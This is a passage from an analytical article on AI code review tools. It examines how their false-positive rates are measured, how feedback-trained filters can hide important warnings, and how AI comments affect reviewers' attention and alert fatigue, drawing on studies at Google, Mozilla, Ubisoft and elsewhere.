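Of 100 comments, developers would reject 56 and welcome 44, meaning they would accept or discuss them. At the reported precision and recall, the trained filter would remove about 72 comments, 49 of them unwelcome and 23 welcome. Of the 28 left, 21 would be welcome. The filter would raise the share of welcome comments from 44% to 75%, but it would also remove about half of the welcome comments.

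Still, the models did learn from the training, since GPT-5.1 scored at most 24% on the same task without it. But the data came from 239 projects, so the models learned what developers in general tend to reject, which may differ from what a particular team rejects. The study also left out comments that nobody answered, which made up about nine in ten of CodeRabbit's inline comments in those projects.

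### When a dismissed warning matters

Suppose the shop trains a similar filter on its own feedback. Over a year, the AI reviewer has posted 40 warnings about swallowed exceptions, and the developers have dismissed 38 of them, all about optional parts of a page. The filter learns to drop such warnings. Then a developer changes the tax lookup so that it catches every exception and, if one occurs, shows the price without tax. An agent correctly warns that this could hide a fault, but the filter drops the warning. The lookup fails for gift cards without a tax category, nobody sees an error, and customers pay too little.

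The filter's prediction was reasonable, because on this record the developers had a 95% chance of dismissing the warning. But by OpenAI's calculation, even a 5% chance can justify a comment. If the tax error would cause the shop 3,000 minutes of work, and, as before, checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes 15, posting the warning saves an average of 150 − 5 − 14 = 131 minutes. The acceptance record shows how often the developers acted on a warning, but not how much work missing one would have caused.

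A team's record of accepted and dismissed comments is an imperfect measure of whether those comments were correct. People dismiss correct comments because they are busy, the project is a prototype, or they prefer another style, and they accept trivial ones because the edit takes a second. A system trained on these decisions learns what the team likes or has time for, along with what is right. If it then filters out every warning about swallowed exceptions, nobody can accept one, so the team stops collecting evidence that might show the filter is wrong.

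But the developers were right about the recommendations panel, and they knew something about their customers that a general rule doesn't cover. A reviewer that ignored their answers would post another 38 useless warnings. Code authors also seem to value local knowledge. Zhong and colleagues found that they adopted 75.8% of the suggested edits in which human reviewers passed on knowledge, such as a project's conventions. This was the highest rate for any type of feedback, compared with 56.5% for human suggestions overall. AI agents made too few suggestions of this type for the study to report a rate. The 75.8% only measures acceptance, and authors may defer to the experienced colleagues who offer such advice, so it is better evidence that authors want this help than that the help is correct.

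The shop's mistake was to let the filter generalize too broadly. A preference limited to the recommendations panel would have removed the unwanted comments and kept the tax warning. CodeRabbit advises developers to explain the reason for a correction so that the system can apply it properly to similar cases. An explanation such as "An empty panel does no harm" partly indicates where the exception ends, which a thumbs-down doesn't do. The shop could also prevent the filter from silencing warnings about prices, tax or payment because of low acceptance alone.

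### Who owns a rule that nobody wrote?

Nobody at the shop decided to stop warnings about swallowed exceptions. Each developer who dismissed one was judging a few lines of code, and the administrator who enabled the filter may never have thought about exceptions. A CodeRabbit learning is at least attributed to a named person, but that person may only have made a remark about one file, which CodeRabbit then turned into a general rule. If an administrator lets the approval delay run out, the rule takes effect without anyone's endorsement.

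A team could give every learned rule an owner, most naturally whoever maintains the code it affects, and let rules without an owner lapse. Automatic expiry only partly replaces ownership. Copilot deletes a fact after 28 days without use, but using it may restart the 28 days, so a wrong fact can remain as long as Copilot keeps using it. CodeRabbit can open a pull request that adds selected learnings to a private repository as a document. Someone then has to approve the text, and colleagues can dispute it as they would any other change.

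To challenge a rule, a developer needs to know its wording, where it applies, who confirmed it and which replies or reactions it came from. CodeRabbit's export supplies much of this. It lists each learning's source pull request, creator, dates and how often the system has used it. It has no column for the comments that a learning prevented, so the shop could not have used it to find the lost tax warning.

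Google kept a similar log for a different purpose. Before releasing AutoCommenter, its engineers ran the system on old reviews and stored its comments in a database without posting them. The shop could save the comments its filter drops and have someone read a sample every month, starting with those on tax and payment code. A trained filter has no written rule to inspect, so this may be the only practical way to find out what it hides from the team.

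## How many of its comments are wrong?

The number of wrong comments found in that monthly sample depends heavily on what the person reading it counts as wrong. In an invented example, the AI reviewer posted 100 comments last month, 50 of them with a suggested edit. An engineer checks every comment against the code and finds that 12 are factually wrong. The shop's records also provide four figures that take less work to get, and people call all of them the "false positive rate".

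| What the shop counts | Result | Rate | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that are factually wrong | 12 of 100 comments | 12% | The engineer may misjudge some of them |
| Comments that a user marked as wrong | 2 of 100 comments | 2% | Most people never click |
| Comments that the author rejected in a reply | 8 of 15 answered comments | 53% | Authors also reject correct comments, and most comments get no reply |
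| Comments with no code change afterwards | 70 of 100 comments | 70% | The author may agree but put off the fix |
| Suggested edits that the author didn't adopt | 42 of 50 edits | 84% | The author may fix the problem another way |

Only the 12% figure is a false-positive rate in the strict sense. The other rates measure what people did, and the shop's filter showed that this is an imperfect guide to whether a comment was correct.

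### Google's "effective false positive"

Confusion about what counts as a wrong comment is older than language-model reviewers. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that ran about 30 automated checkers on every proposed change at Google and posted their findings, unasked, as review comments. Sadowski and colleagues noticed that people who write such checkers use "false positive" to mean an incorrect report, while the developers who receive the comments use it to mean any report they didn't want to see.

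Google left the judgement to the developer, defining an effective false positive as any report "where a user chooses not to take action to resolve the report". This definition can work for or against a tool. Google gives the example of a Java check that warns when code searches a table's values, because programmers often mean to search its keys. If the developer did mean to search the values, the warning is mistaken, but she may still respond by switching to a method with a clearer name, in which case it isn't an effective false positive. A warning about a real fault is an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand it and leaves the code alone.

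This suits Google's decision about whether to let a checker keep interrupting people, but it is less suited to finding out whether a tool is right about the code. If the shop's author ignores the null warning because they don't see how a gift card could reach the product page, the warning counts as an effective false positive even though the page still crashes.

To monitor the checkers, Google used clicks. A reviewer could click "Please fix" under a finding, an author could click "Apply fix", and either could click "Not useful":

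not-useful rate = "Not useful" ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

Google put a checker on probation if its rate was 10% or more, and might turn it off if the rate was above 25%. The rate across all checkers was typically around 5%. On an average day, developers clicked "Not useful" 48 times and reviewers clicked "Please fix" 716 times.

The formula doesn't match the definition, however. By the definition, a comment that everyone ignores is an effective false positive, but the formula leaves it out because nobody clicked. The checkers produced about 93,000 findings a day. Most never appeared in a review because they concerned unchanged lines, and Google couldn't measure how many of the rest anyone read. Sadowski and colleagues also point to a bias in the other direction, since many developers fixed a problem in their own editor before a reviewer could click anything.

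*Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, says that industry rarely measures precision and recall because it lacks "ground truth", a complete list of the defects in a large codebase. Companies more often measure the fix rate, which is how often a comment leads to a code change within the same review. A low fix rate shows that something is wrong with a rule, but the cause could be false alarms or advice that nobody can act on.

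### Why developers rejected CodeRabbit's comments

Lin and colleagues measured how often developers rejected CodeRabbit's comments, using 31,073 that had received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of them, called in a colleague to discuss 7.3%, and rejected 56.3%.

In 43.3% of the 17,500 rejections, the problem didn't exist, so the reasons for rejection don't support the claim that more than half the comments are wrong. In the 42% mentioned earlier, the comment was valid but didn't fit how the team worked, because of either a deliberate compromise (23.7% of all rejections) or a difference of style (18.3%). In a further 10.0%, the comment concerned something outside the purpose of the pull request, and in 4.7% it raised a point the team had already dealt with.

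Of every 100 answered comments, about 24 were false positives, about 24 were valid but a poor fit, and about 8 were redundant or out of scope. Lin and colleagues also count those last 8 as invalid, so their total for invalid comments is 58% of rejections. But a comment that is unwanted because it belongs in a different pull request can still describe a real problem.

Most of the false positives had one of two causes. In 43.4% of them, CodeRabbit had misread the code under review. In one case, it warned that a helper function would crash because two names the function used were never imported, but the developer had already removed the function. In another 43.0%, CodeRabbit had misunderstood how the system as a whole behaved. For example, it warned that a page might keep loading new results forever, although the server reports when there are no more. Only 10.3% came from failing to see code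 in another file, so letting an AI reviewer open more files, as the newer designs do, would remove some false positives but probably not most of them.

Comments about how the program works, such as the shop's null warning, matter most, but they were also wrong more often. Of these, 35.1% were invalid, compared with 25.1% of comments about how easy the program is to maintain. Yet developers rejected the two kinds at almost the same rate, 56.2% and 56.7%.

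These figures depend on how GPT-5.1 labelled the replies. The researchers told it to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed to act or called in another person by name. A reply that asked CodeRabbit for an explanation therefore counted as a rejection. The labels also depend on the developer being right. If the shop's author replied "every product has a category", the warning would count as a false positive even if gift cards had no category.

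The comments date from September 2023 to September 2025, and the accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month, so CodeRabbit probably performed better at the end of the period than its average.

The biggest uncertainty is how developers judged the other nine-tenths of CodeRabbit's 332,693 inline comments in these projects, which got no reply. Someone who agrees with a comment may just fix the code, and someone who disagrees may just move on, so silence shouldn't be counted as either agreement or rejection. In their own sample of projects, Zhong and colleagues found that when an AI agent commented on a person's code, 24.5% of the conversations had no reply but were followed by a related change in the merged code. Since 85% to 87% of conversations opened by agents had no reply, a related change followed a little over a quarter of the unanswered comments.

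### Suggested edits that authors didn't adopt

Zhong and colleagues also looked at comments that included replacement code. Code authors adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 replacements that AI agents suggested and 56.5% of the 25,673 that people suggested.

An edit counted as adopted only if a later commit changed the exact line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, the author didn't undo the change before merging, and the pull request was merged. These tests are a sensible way to check whether suggested code survived, but they can miss a useful comment. If the shop's author responded to the null warning by giving gift cards a standard tax category in the catalogue, the problem would be gone, but the suggested null check would count as not adopted.

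The researchers took a random sample of 383 agent-suggested edits that had received a reply but weren't adopted, and sorted them by the reason. The most common reason, at 28.7%, was that the suggested code was incorrect. In 24.0% of cases, the developer had fixed the problem another way. In 16.4%, the edit was unnecessary or the code already handled the problem. In 11.2%, the developer claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching commit. In most of the remaining cases, the developer preferred a different style or put the work off.

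An incorrect edit doesn't always mean the warning was wrong either. A null check in the wrong place might break the build even though the page does crash for gift cards.

Authors also turn down many edits from colleagues, 43.5% of them in Zhong and colleagues' data. *Demystifying Code Snippets in Code Reviews* (2023), a study of the large open-source communities OpenStack and Qt, found that developers accepted 62.1% of the code that reviewers suggested. The rate was highest for edits that brought code into line with the project's style, at 73.9%, and lowest for those that improved an implementation, at 57.7%. Some developers rejected a suggestion because it contained a mistake, but others had chosen another solution or deleted the code in question.

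So the 83.4% of agent edits that authors didn't adopt is not an error rate. Authors still adopted people's edits much more often, and differences in what agents and people comment on don't explain the gap. For defects alone, authors adopted 16.7% of agents' edits and 53.7% of people's. People may do better partly because they are more selective. They attached an edit to 20.8% of the conversations they opened, presumably when they were fairly sure of it, while agents did so in 56.6%. An author may also find it harder to ignore a colleague whose approval she needs than a tool whose comments she can leave unanswered.

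### When reviewers judge every comment

One way to avoid this silence is to have someone decide on each comment. Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an LLM-based Review Assistant in Practice*, did this at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and at the games company Ubisoft. Their tool, RevMate, used GPT-4o to draft comments, and the human reviewer could add each one to the review or ignore it. Reviewers who ignored a comment were asked to choose a reason. The developer who wrote the code saw only the comments that the reviewer had accepted.

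Reviewers accepted 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They marked another 14.6% at Mozilla and 20.5% at Ubisoft as valuable without posting them. The 20.5% at Ubisoft included 12.8% that would have been more useful to the author before the review began and 7.7% that were useful to the reviewer as a tip.

Ubisoft's *Impact of an LLM-based Code Review Assistant in practice* (2025) gives more detail on the company's half of the study, in which 31 reviewers judged about 1,200 comments over six weeks. Among the comments they didn't accept, they marked as incorrect 15.6% of those about how the program works and 25% of those about restructuring the code. That works out at roughly 15% of all the comments, although reviewers declined to post more than nine in ten.

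Reviewers accepted 18.6% of the restructuring comments but only 5.2% of those about how the program works, even though they called the latter incorrect less often. Ubisoft's explanation is that the model wrote fewer risky comments of this harder kind and more obvious or trivial ones, which reviewers had little reason to post. An AI reviewer can thus have a low error rate because it says little that could be wrong. For example, "Consider whether the tax category may be missing" can't be false, but the author still has to find out whether the shop has a problem.

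A small survey at the telecoms company Ericsson is consistent with this. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) had nine developers use a review tool for fifteen days and asked what was lacking in its unsatisfactory reviews. Four said the tool sometimes just explained the code, three that it focused on irrelevant areas, and two that it was factually incorrect. The survey is too small, and its Llama 2-generation models too old, to give an error rate for current products, but it illustrates how a comment can be useless without being false.

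Ubisoft's data also give a reason to distrust the fix rate. After a reviewer accepted one of RevMate's comments, the author changed the surrounding block of code 73.9% of the time, compared with 73.2% for comments that people wrote. So about a quarter of the comments that an experienced person thought worth posting led to no change nearby.

Unlike with the unprompted reviewers, a person filtered RevMate's comments before the author saw them. Reviewers may have judged a comment more strictly when it would appear in their own review than when a bot would post it.

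### How "under 1%" can also be true

Compared with these results, Anthropic's claim that its engineers mark under 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect looks impossible. Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests* quotes the company as saying that large pull requests, with over 1,000 changed lines, averaged 7.5 findings. Even at a full 1%, engineers would mark only about one finding as incorrect in every 13 large pull requests.

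Most of the difference could come from the denominator. Anthropic's percentage is a share of all findings, so a finding that nobody marked counts as correct. Measured that way, CodeRabbit's 7,570 false positives are only 2.3% of all the comments it posted, though they are 24% of the comments that developers answered. Anthropic's statement doesn't include the number of findings that engineers rated. If they rated 100 of 1,000 findings and marked 9 as incorrect, the company could truthfully report 0.9%, while the rate among rated findings would be 9%.

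The question of how many comments are incorrect also leaves out findings that are trivial, unwanted or out of scope, which made up more than half of CodeRabbit's rejections.

The rest may be a real difference in quality. Anthropic's system checks its candidates before posting them, and it ran on models from early 2026, months after the last CodeRabbit comment in the study. Its users were engineers at the company that built it, working on their own code, while CodeRabbit's users worked on 239 open-source projects. Anthropic's engineers may know better how to set up the tool, and they may also be more inclined to give it the benefit of the doubt. Readers can't tell from a published percentage how much each of these contributes. An outsider could find out by checking a random sample of findings, including the unmarked ones, against the code.

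Studies in which people judged correctness more directly gave fairly similar results. About 24% of CodeRabbit's answered comments were false positives, as were roughly 15% of RevMate's at Ubisoft. At ByteDance, precision peaked at 75%, so at least 25% of comments were wrong. All of these systems predate the models of 2026, so the results are better evidence of what was normal until 2025 than of what a team would get today. Still, they suggest that the very high figures based on rejections and unadopted edits overstate factual error by a factor of two or more.

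### Why rare defects produce many false alarms

Even an accurate AI reviewer can post mostly wrong comments, because most code is fine. Suppose a change has 100 places where a comment could go, and 2 of them contain a defect. The AI reviewer catches 80% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the sound places. On average it raises 1.6 true alarms (80% of 2) and 4.9 false ones (5% of 98):

precision = 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 4.9) ≈ 25%

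In statistics, the "false positive rate" is the share of sound places in the code that the tool flags. A vendor could accurately advertise a rate of 5% here, and a developer could still be right to complain that 75% of the comments are wrong.

Precision also depends on how many defects the code contains. If a hurried team left 10 defects in the same 100 places, the tool would raise 8 true alarms and 4.5 false ones, for a precision of 64%. If a careful team left one defect in every 500 places, precision would fall to about 3%. The tool is identical in all three cases, so precision measured on one project is a poor guide to precision on another. A team that fixes more of its own mistakes before opening a pull request should therefore expect a higher share of false alarms.

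To reach a true error rate of 1% under these conditions while still catching 80% of the defects, the tool could flag only about one sound place in 6,000, instead of one in 20.

Filtering gets part of the way. Suppose a second step drops 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. That leaves 1.44 true alarms and 0.49 false ones:

precision = 1.44 ÷ (1.44 + 0.49) ≈ 75%

recall = 1.44 ÷ 2 = 72%

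Precision has tripled, and recall has fallen from 80% to 72%. Real filters may do worse. The rejection predictor, for example, would have removed about half of the welcome comments.

Over 100 such changes, the filter saves people from 441 false alarms but hides 16 real defects. Using the earlier estimates of 5 minutes to check a comment and another 15 lost to a false alarm, it saves about 148 hours. The filter is therefore worthwhile if the average hidden defect causes less than about nine hours of work, even before allowing for developers who stop reading a noisy reviewer. The gift card crash, at 300 minutes, is under that limit, but the unnoticed tax error, at 3,000 minutes, far exceeds it.

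The shop can estimate the AI reviewer's precision by checking its comments, but recall is much harder to measure. Developers can't mark a comment that never appeared, so none of the five rates at the start of this section would change if the reviewer missed every serious defect. One solution is to plant defects. Ramesh and colleagues put bugs into 15 pieces of code, and the model found bugs in every one, but they describe these bugs as relatively easy to catch. A bug invented for a test tends to sit in the code under review, whereas the gift card problem depends on an old route through another file.

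A benchmark can instead use past changes with bugs that the team found later. These bugs are more realistic, but the list is never complete. If an AI reviewer points out a real bug that nobody has found yet, the benchmark will count the comment as a false positive unless a person checks it.

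## What do unasked comments do to a reviewer's attention?

Even a correct comment takes some attention from the shop's reviewer. When he opens the tax change, three AI comments are already beside the diff. He has to read them or decide not to, and they point him to particular lines before he has formed his own view of the code. This effect on his attention is harder to study than the error rate, because researchers have to observe the reviewer as well as the comments.

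### Interruption and extra reading

Review interrupts other work even without AI. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, interviewed seven people at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Speaking of task switching in general, one engineer estimated, without measuring it, that a three-minute switch loses 20 minutes. Unprompted comments probably add such switches mainly for the author of a change, who has to return to work she thought was finished each time a new batch arrives. The reviewer is usually already reading the change when he sees the comments, but they can still divert his attention. For example, he may be following a price from the catalogue to the product page when he comes to a comment about a variable name, which requires a different kind of judgement.

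Suppose a reviewer handles 20 changes a week, each with three AI comments, and takes a minute to check each comment against the code. The checking would take an hour a week. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, the median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). The comments would take up 10% to 17% of that respondent's review time. That could easily be worthwhile if a few comments catch real problems, but not if they are all trivial for a month.

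People may also check AI output meant for someone else. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool at Meta that turns a human reviewer's comment into a patch, a ready-made edit that the author can apply. In a randomised trial in October and November 2024, reviews took longer when the tool displayed more patches. The patches were meant for authors, but reviewers felt responsible for checking them too. Meta's next design collapsed the patches in the reviewer's view. Unlike unasked comments, these patches responded to something the reviewer had written, but a reviewer could feel the same duty to check a bot's unasked comment on a change he is about to approve.

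### Repeated false alarms

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to warnings after many have proved useless. It is familiar from hospital monitors and cockpit alarms, and an engineer at WirelessCar described the same problem with automated code checks: "if they're not good enough, you stop reading them". People then miss the real problems among the false ones. None of the seven interviewees had used AI as a formal part of code review, so the engineer's comment was a prediction based on other tools.

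The damage depends on how quickly attention falls. One simple assumption is that a reviewer checks warnings about as often as they have turned out to be right, a pattern that psychologists call probability matching. In the earlier example of a change with two defects, the unfiltered AI reviewer raised 1.6 true alarms at a precision of 25%, and the filtered one raised 1.44 at 75%. A person who checked comments in those proportions would examine this many true alarms per change:

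unfiltered: 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40

filtered: 1.44 × 0.75 = 1.08

The filter discards a tenth of the true alarms, yet the reviewer ends up examining nearly three times as many.

Real reviewers can be more selective than this. The colleague might read everything marked "Important" and skip the nits, which works as long as the labels are right. He might also learn to skip a whole subject. After dozens of useless warnings about swallowed exceptions, he may dismiss the one about the tax lookup on sight, as the shop's trained filter did. The shop has no record of the comments he skimmed, though it can log those a filter drops.

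How fast this happens in code review is still largely unknown. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on pull requests written by AI, lists fatigue and automation bias among the effects on reviewers that need controlled and field studies. Such a study could follow the same reviewers for months and measure whether they act on fewer true warnings after seeing more false ones. For now, the claim that AI reviewers cause alert fatigue rests mostly on interviews, experience with other alarms, and low response rates that could have other causes.

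### The pull of flagged lines

A comment can also draw attention away from the code around it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment with 29 developers (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024). The participants had 11.4 years of programming experience on average, and all were professional developers, 28 current and one former.

The participants reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. There were six programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and the versions were 75 to 528 lines long. The researchers had planted 48 problems in them. Most of these made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating a condition, and the rest were functional bugs. The experiment had three conditions:

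- In the manual condition, participants had only the code.
- In the GPT-4 condition, they also received a review that GPT-4 had written through ChatGPT Plus, in response to a one-sentence prompt for a detailed code review.
- In the complete condition, they received a review that named every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told participants that it was automatically generated.

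Participants given either supplied review could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. The analysis compared 24 reviews per condition, with the same mix of programs in each.

| Result | Manual | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
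| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With GPT-4's review, participants as a group commented on 23% fewer different lines than in the manual condition. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, but people who worked from the code alone commented on different places from one another, while those who started from an AI review tended to stay with the lines it commented on. In one Java program, three manual reviewers raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had commented on, compared with three such issues from three reviewers who had GPT-4's comments. A second reviewer on a risky change adds less if both reviewers follow the same comments.

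These figures show where people commented, which may differ from where they looked, since someone can read every line carefully and find nothing to add. But here there were more problems to find. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the reviewers who started from them finished with a median of 50%, the same as those who had no help. The AI's findings seem to have replaced some of the problems people would have found themselves.

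The experiment was small, however, and the 50% in both conditions doesn't prove that the AI review had no effect. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which GPT-4's review changed the logarithm of the odds of finding a planted problem by −0.004, with a standard error of 0.351. An approximate 95% range for the change in the odds is:

exp(−0.004 ± 1.96 × 0.351) ≈ 0.50 to 1.98

So the data fit an AI review that halves the odds as well as one that nearly doubles them.

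Participants kept an average of 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, which accounts for much of the longer list. The researchers had two outside developers rate the severity of issues from 1 (needn't hold up approval) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted problems averaged 2.2, other issues that people found without help averaged 1.8, and other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. For instance, GPT-4 suggested more explanatory comments for a method whose code was fairly clear, but missed that a function converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. The two developers' ratings agreed only modestly, but the pattern is plausible. With GPT-4's help, reviewers reported more minor issues but not a greater number of serious ones.

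The AI reviews didn't save time either. The table shows that participants took about 14 minutes longer on average with an AI review, though this difference could be due to chance. Even when every comment was correct, participants still had to understand it and check it against the code. Their confidence didn't differ significantly between the conditions.

GPT-4 is much weaker than the models in current AI reviewers, and the researchers gave it a vague prompt of the kind that Cloudflare abandoned. A better system would presumably find more of the planted problems. In the complete condition, the review included all of them, but participants still covered fewer different lines than the manual group and saved no time. Better models may therefore make this pull on reviewers' attention less harmful but no weaker. If the AI has found every serious problem, a reviewer who looks only at its comments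 loses little, but there is no way to know in advance that it has.

The setting also differed from unprompted review in ways that could matter. Participants read whole programs they had never seen rather than diffs from a familiar project. They also treated the AI review as a draft of their own review, whereas the shop's colleague finds comments that a bot posted under its own name. He can ignore those more easily, so they could influence him less.

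*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) overstates the experiment's result, citing it as evidence that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. Participants found the same median share of planted problems with GPT-4's review as without it, and the extra time wasn't statistically significant. The 2026 paper compares ChatGPT-4 Turbo with human reviewers and doesn't repeat the experiment.

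Reviewers' attention is easy to steer even without AI. Tufano and colleagues summarise an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people reviewed changes whose files appeared in different orders, and were more likely to find a bug in a file they inspected early. In another experiment, by Spadini and colleagues, 85 people reviewed code with or without existing comments, and the comments helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. This doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result. The null warning could prompt the colleague to look for other missing values, which would help if the change contained another one, but it wouldn't help him notice that the page rounds the tax in the wrong direction.

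### What eye tracking adds

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to record where 32 practitioners from 20 organisations looked while reviewing code. The experiment tested the effect of labels on code, not of AI review comments. Each participant reviewed four short Python files, and in two of them some passages were labelled as generated by an AI tool. People had in fact written all the code, and each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

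Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled passages, up to 60% longer for the more complex code. The jumps between resting points, which the researchers use to measure thoroughness, were about the same length with or without the label. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

Besides naming a source, the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the screen highlighted the whole passage. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing it with the code. The researchers also didn't assess whether anyone found more faults.

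This supports only a limited inference about AI comments. Text attached to a few lines can change how long people spend on them, even if most readers believe they judge everything alike. Each file had a ten-minute limit, and under such a limit, extra time on some lines may leave less for others. Looking longer doesn't necessarily change the verdict, though. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants rated code labeled with its author's job title and a statement of whether the author had used AI. Seniority biased the ratings, but the AI statement didn't.

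### Does it matter who asked?

If AI comments steer reviewers' attention, reviewers might do better with an assistant that comments only when asked. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues compared unasked and requested comments in a field experiment with ten people at WirelessCar. Each participant reviewed two of the company's pull requests with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini model, which ran in a separate chat window. The assistant gave a summary and a list of possible concerns before the participant began one review, and waited for questions in the other. The researchers built the second mode partly in response to the finding that highlighted lines can make reviewers miss other areas.

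Participants preferred the upfront review overall, especially for pull requests that were large or in unfamiliar code. Four of the ten belonged to the team that owned the code, so the researchers could compare people with different knowledge of it. Some participants said they would rather ask questions when they knew the codebase well or wanted full control. Preferences also depended on the risk of the change, and one participant would let the AI do most of the work on a small, safe one. Another feared being "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. A third expected to miss fewer problems with such a tool. Several had trouble telling the important findings from the minor ones in a long summary.

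These are opinions about comfort and usefulness. The experiment didn't count the defects participants found or track where they looked, and people may well prefer the mode that narrows their reading. The two modes also differed in more than timing, because the researchers encouraged on-demand participants to ask specific questions instead of requesting an overall summary. That summary was a large part of what people liked about the upfront mode. The result is therefore good evidence that developers want help getting oriented, but weaker evidence that they want a list of unasked criticisms. A tool could provide the summary immediately and hold back its comments until the reviewer asks.

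Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied comments in real projects from 16 AI review tools that run on GitHub's automation service. Four of the tools supplied enough usable comments for a detailed analysis. Language models judged which comments made a specific suggestion and whether the code's author later acted on it. The table shows how often authors acted on these suggestions.

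| Tool | Automatic trigger | Manual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 6.8% of 1,595 comments | 12.8% of 86 comments |
| code-review-gpt | 0.5% of 602 | 22.2% of 18 |
| ai-pr-reviewer (from CodeRabbit) | 25.7% of 534 | no data |
| ai-codereviewer | 7.1% of 155 | no data |
| All four | 9.0% of 2,886 | 14.4% of 104 |

The overall difference isn't statistically significant. Manually triggered comments did significantly better within each of the two tools that had both kinds of trigger, but the counts are tiny. The 22.2% for code-review-gpt is four comments out of 18.

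Sun and colleagues suggest that the volume of feedback from automatic reviews makes developers less willing to respond, which would be a form of alert fatigue. But there are simpler explanations. People may request a review when they suspect a problem or have time to fix one, and would then act on more comments even if these were no better than the comments from automatic reviews. The researchers also counted a trigger as manual whenever the project had attached a condition to it. The condition is typically a label that a developer adds to the pull request, but it can also be one that nobody sets for that particular pull request.

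The design of the tool seems to matter more than the trigger. All of CodeRabbit's comments in this comparison were automatic, yet authors acted on a larger share of them than of any other group in the table. Fewer comments don't explain this, since in the full dataset CodeRabbit averaged about 11 per pull request and ChatGPT-CodeReview about 9. CodeRabbit attached its comments to specific lines and told the model to avoid generalities. ChatGPT-CodeReview put a single comment at the end of each file's changes, so the author had to work out which lines it referred to, and its default prompt was short and generic.

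All four tools used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. They also measure what authors changed rather than what reviewers read.

### What a missing reply can mean

Zhong and colleagues found that 85% to 87% of the conversations that AI agents opened ended with the first comment. Some of this silence is acceptance, since a related code change followed a little over a quarter of the unanswered comments. But roughly 60% of the conversations that agents opened about people's code had neither a reply nor a related change. A few of these comments may still have been useful, because the researchers counted any pull request that closed without merging as unchanged, even if its author had fixed something in it.

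For the rest, the author may have read the comment and found it irrelevant, agreed with it but put the work off, or stopped reading the AI's comments weeks ago. Only the last of these is alert fatigue, but the record is the same in all three cases.

A reply isn't a reliable sign that a comment was useful, either. When a person answered the agent, 19.1% of conversations ended with a related change, and the share was 7.2% after another exchange between them. People may reply mainly when they disagree, which would fit the high rejection rate among CodeRabbit's answered comments. Tools also differed in how often their conversations continued after the opening comment, at 7.3% for Claude Code and 19.8% for Google's Gemini Code Assist.

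Fatigue should show up as a change over time. A developer who tires of the AI reviewer will act on fewer comments than she did in the first month, even when they are just as good, whereas one who never found the comments relevant to her work will act on few from the start. The share of answered CodeRabbit comments that developers accepted rose over two years, but this doesn't rule out fatigue, because the figures leave out unanswered comments and a tired developer would not answer.

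### Reading the code before the comments

One remedy is for the human reviewer to read the code before seeing the AI's comments. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order, and a WirelessCar participant proposed a version in which the AI would first summarise the code, the participant would look for problems alone, and the AI would then point out any that remained. Neither study tested the idea, so the case for it is inferred from what happened when reviewers saw the AI's comments first.

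The experiment's figures give a rough idea of what a team might gain. Participants without help reported a median of 50% of the planted problems, and GPT-4 reported 42% on average. If the two missed problems independently of each other, reading first and then adding the AI's findings would give:

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71

The estimate is 71%, compared with 50% when people started from GPT-4's review. The real gain would probably be smaller, because problems that are hard for a person to notice are often hard for a model too. If GPT-4 found only problems that the person had already found, there would be no gain. The estimate also assumes that the colleague checks the AI's comments properly at the end, when he is tired and may feel that he has finished.

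Showing the AI's comments only after a full manual review also has drawbacks. The researchers expect this order to catch more problems but not to save time, since the comments become an additional check. The human reviewer will sometimes write up a problem that the AI has already described. A newcomer to the code would lose the early orientation that participants at WirelessCar liked, unless the tool still showed a summary. Hiding existing comments also means they can't help the reviewer find similar bugs.

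Unprompted AI review makes it hard to have a person read a change before seeing the AI's comments. Half of Cloudflare's AI reviews finish in under four minutes, so the comments are usually posted before a colleague opens the change. Asking human reviewers not to look at the comments is unlikely to work when they appear beside the code. The platform would have to hide the comments from human reviewers until they submit their own reviews.

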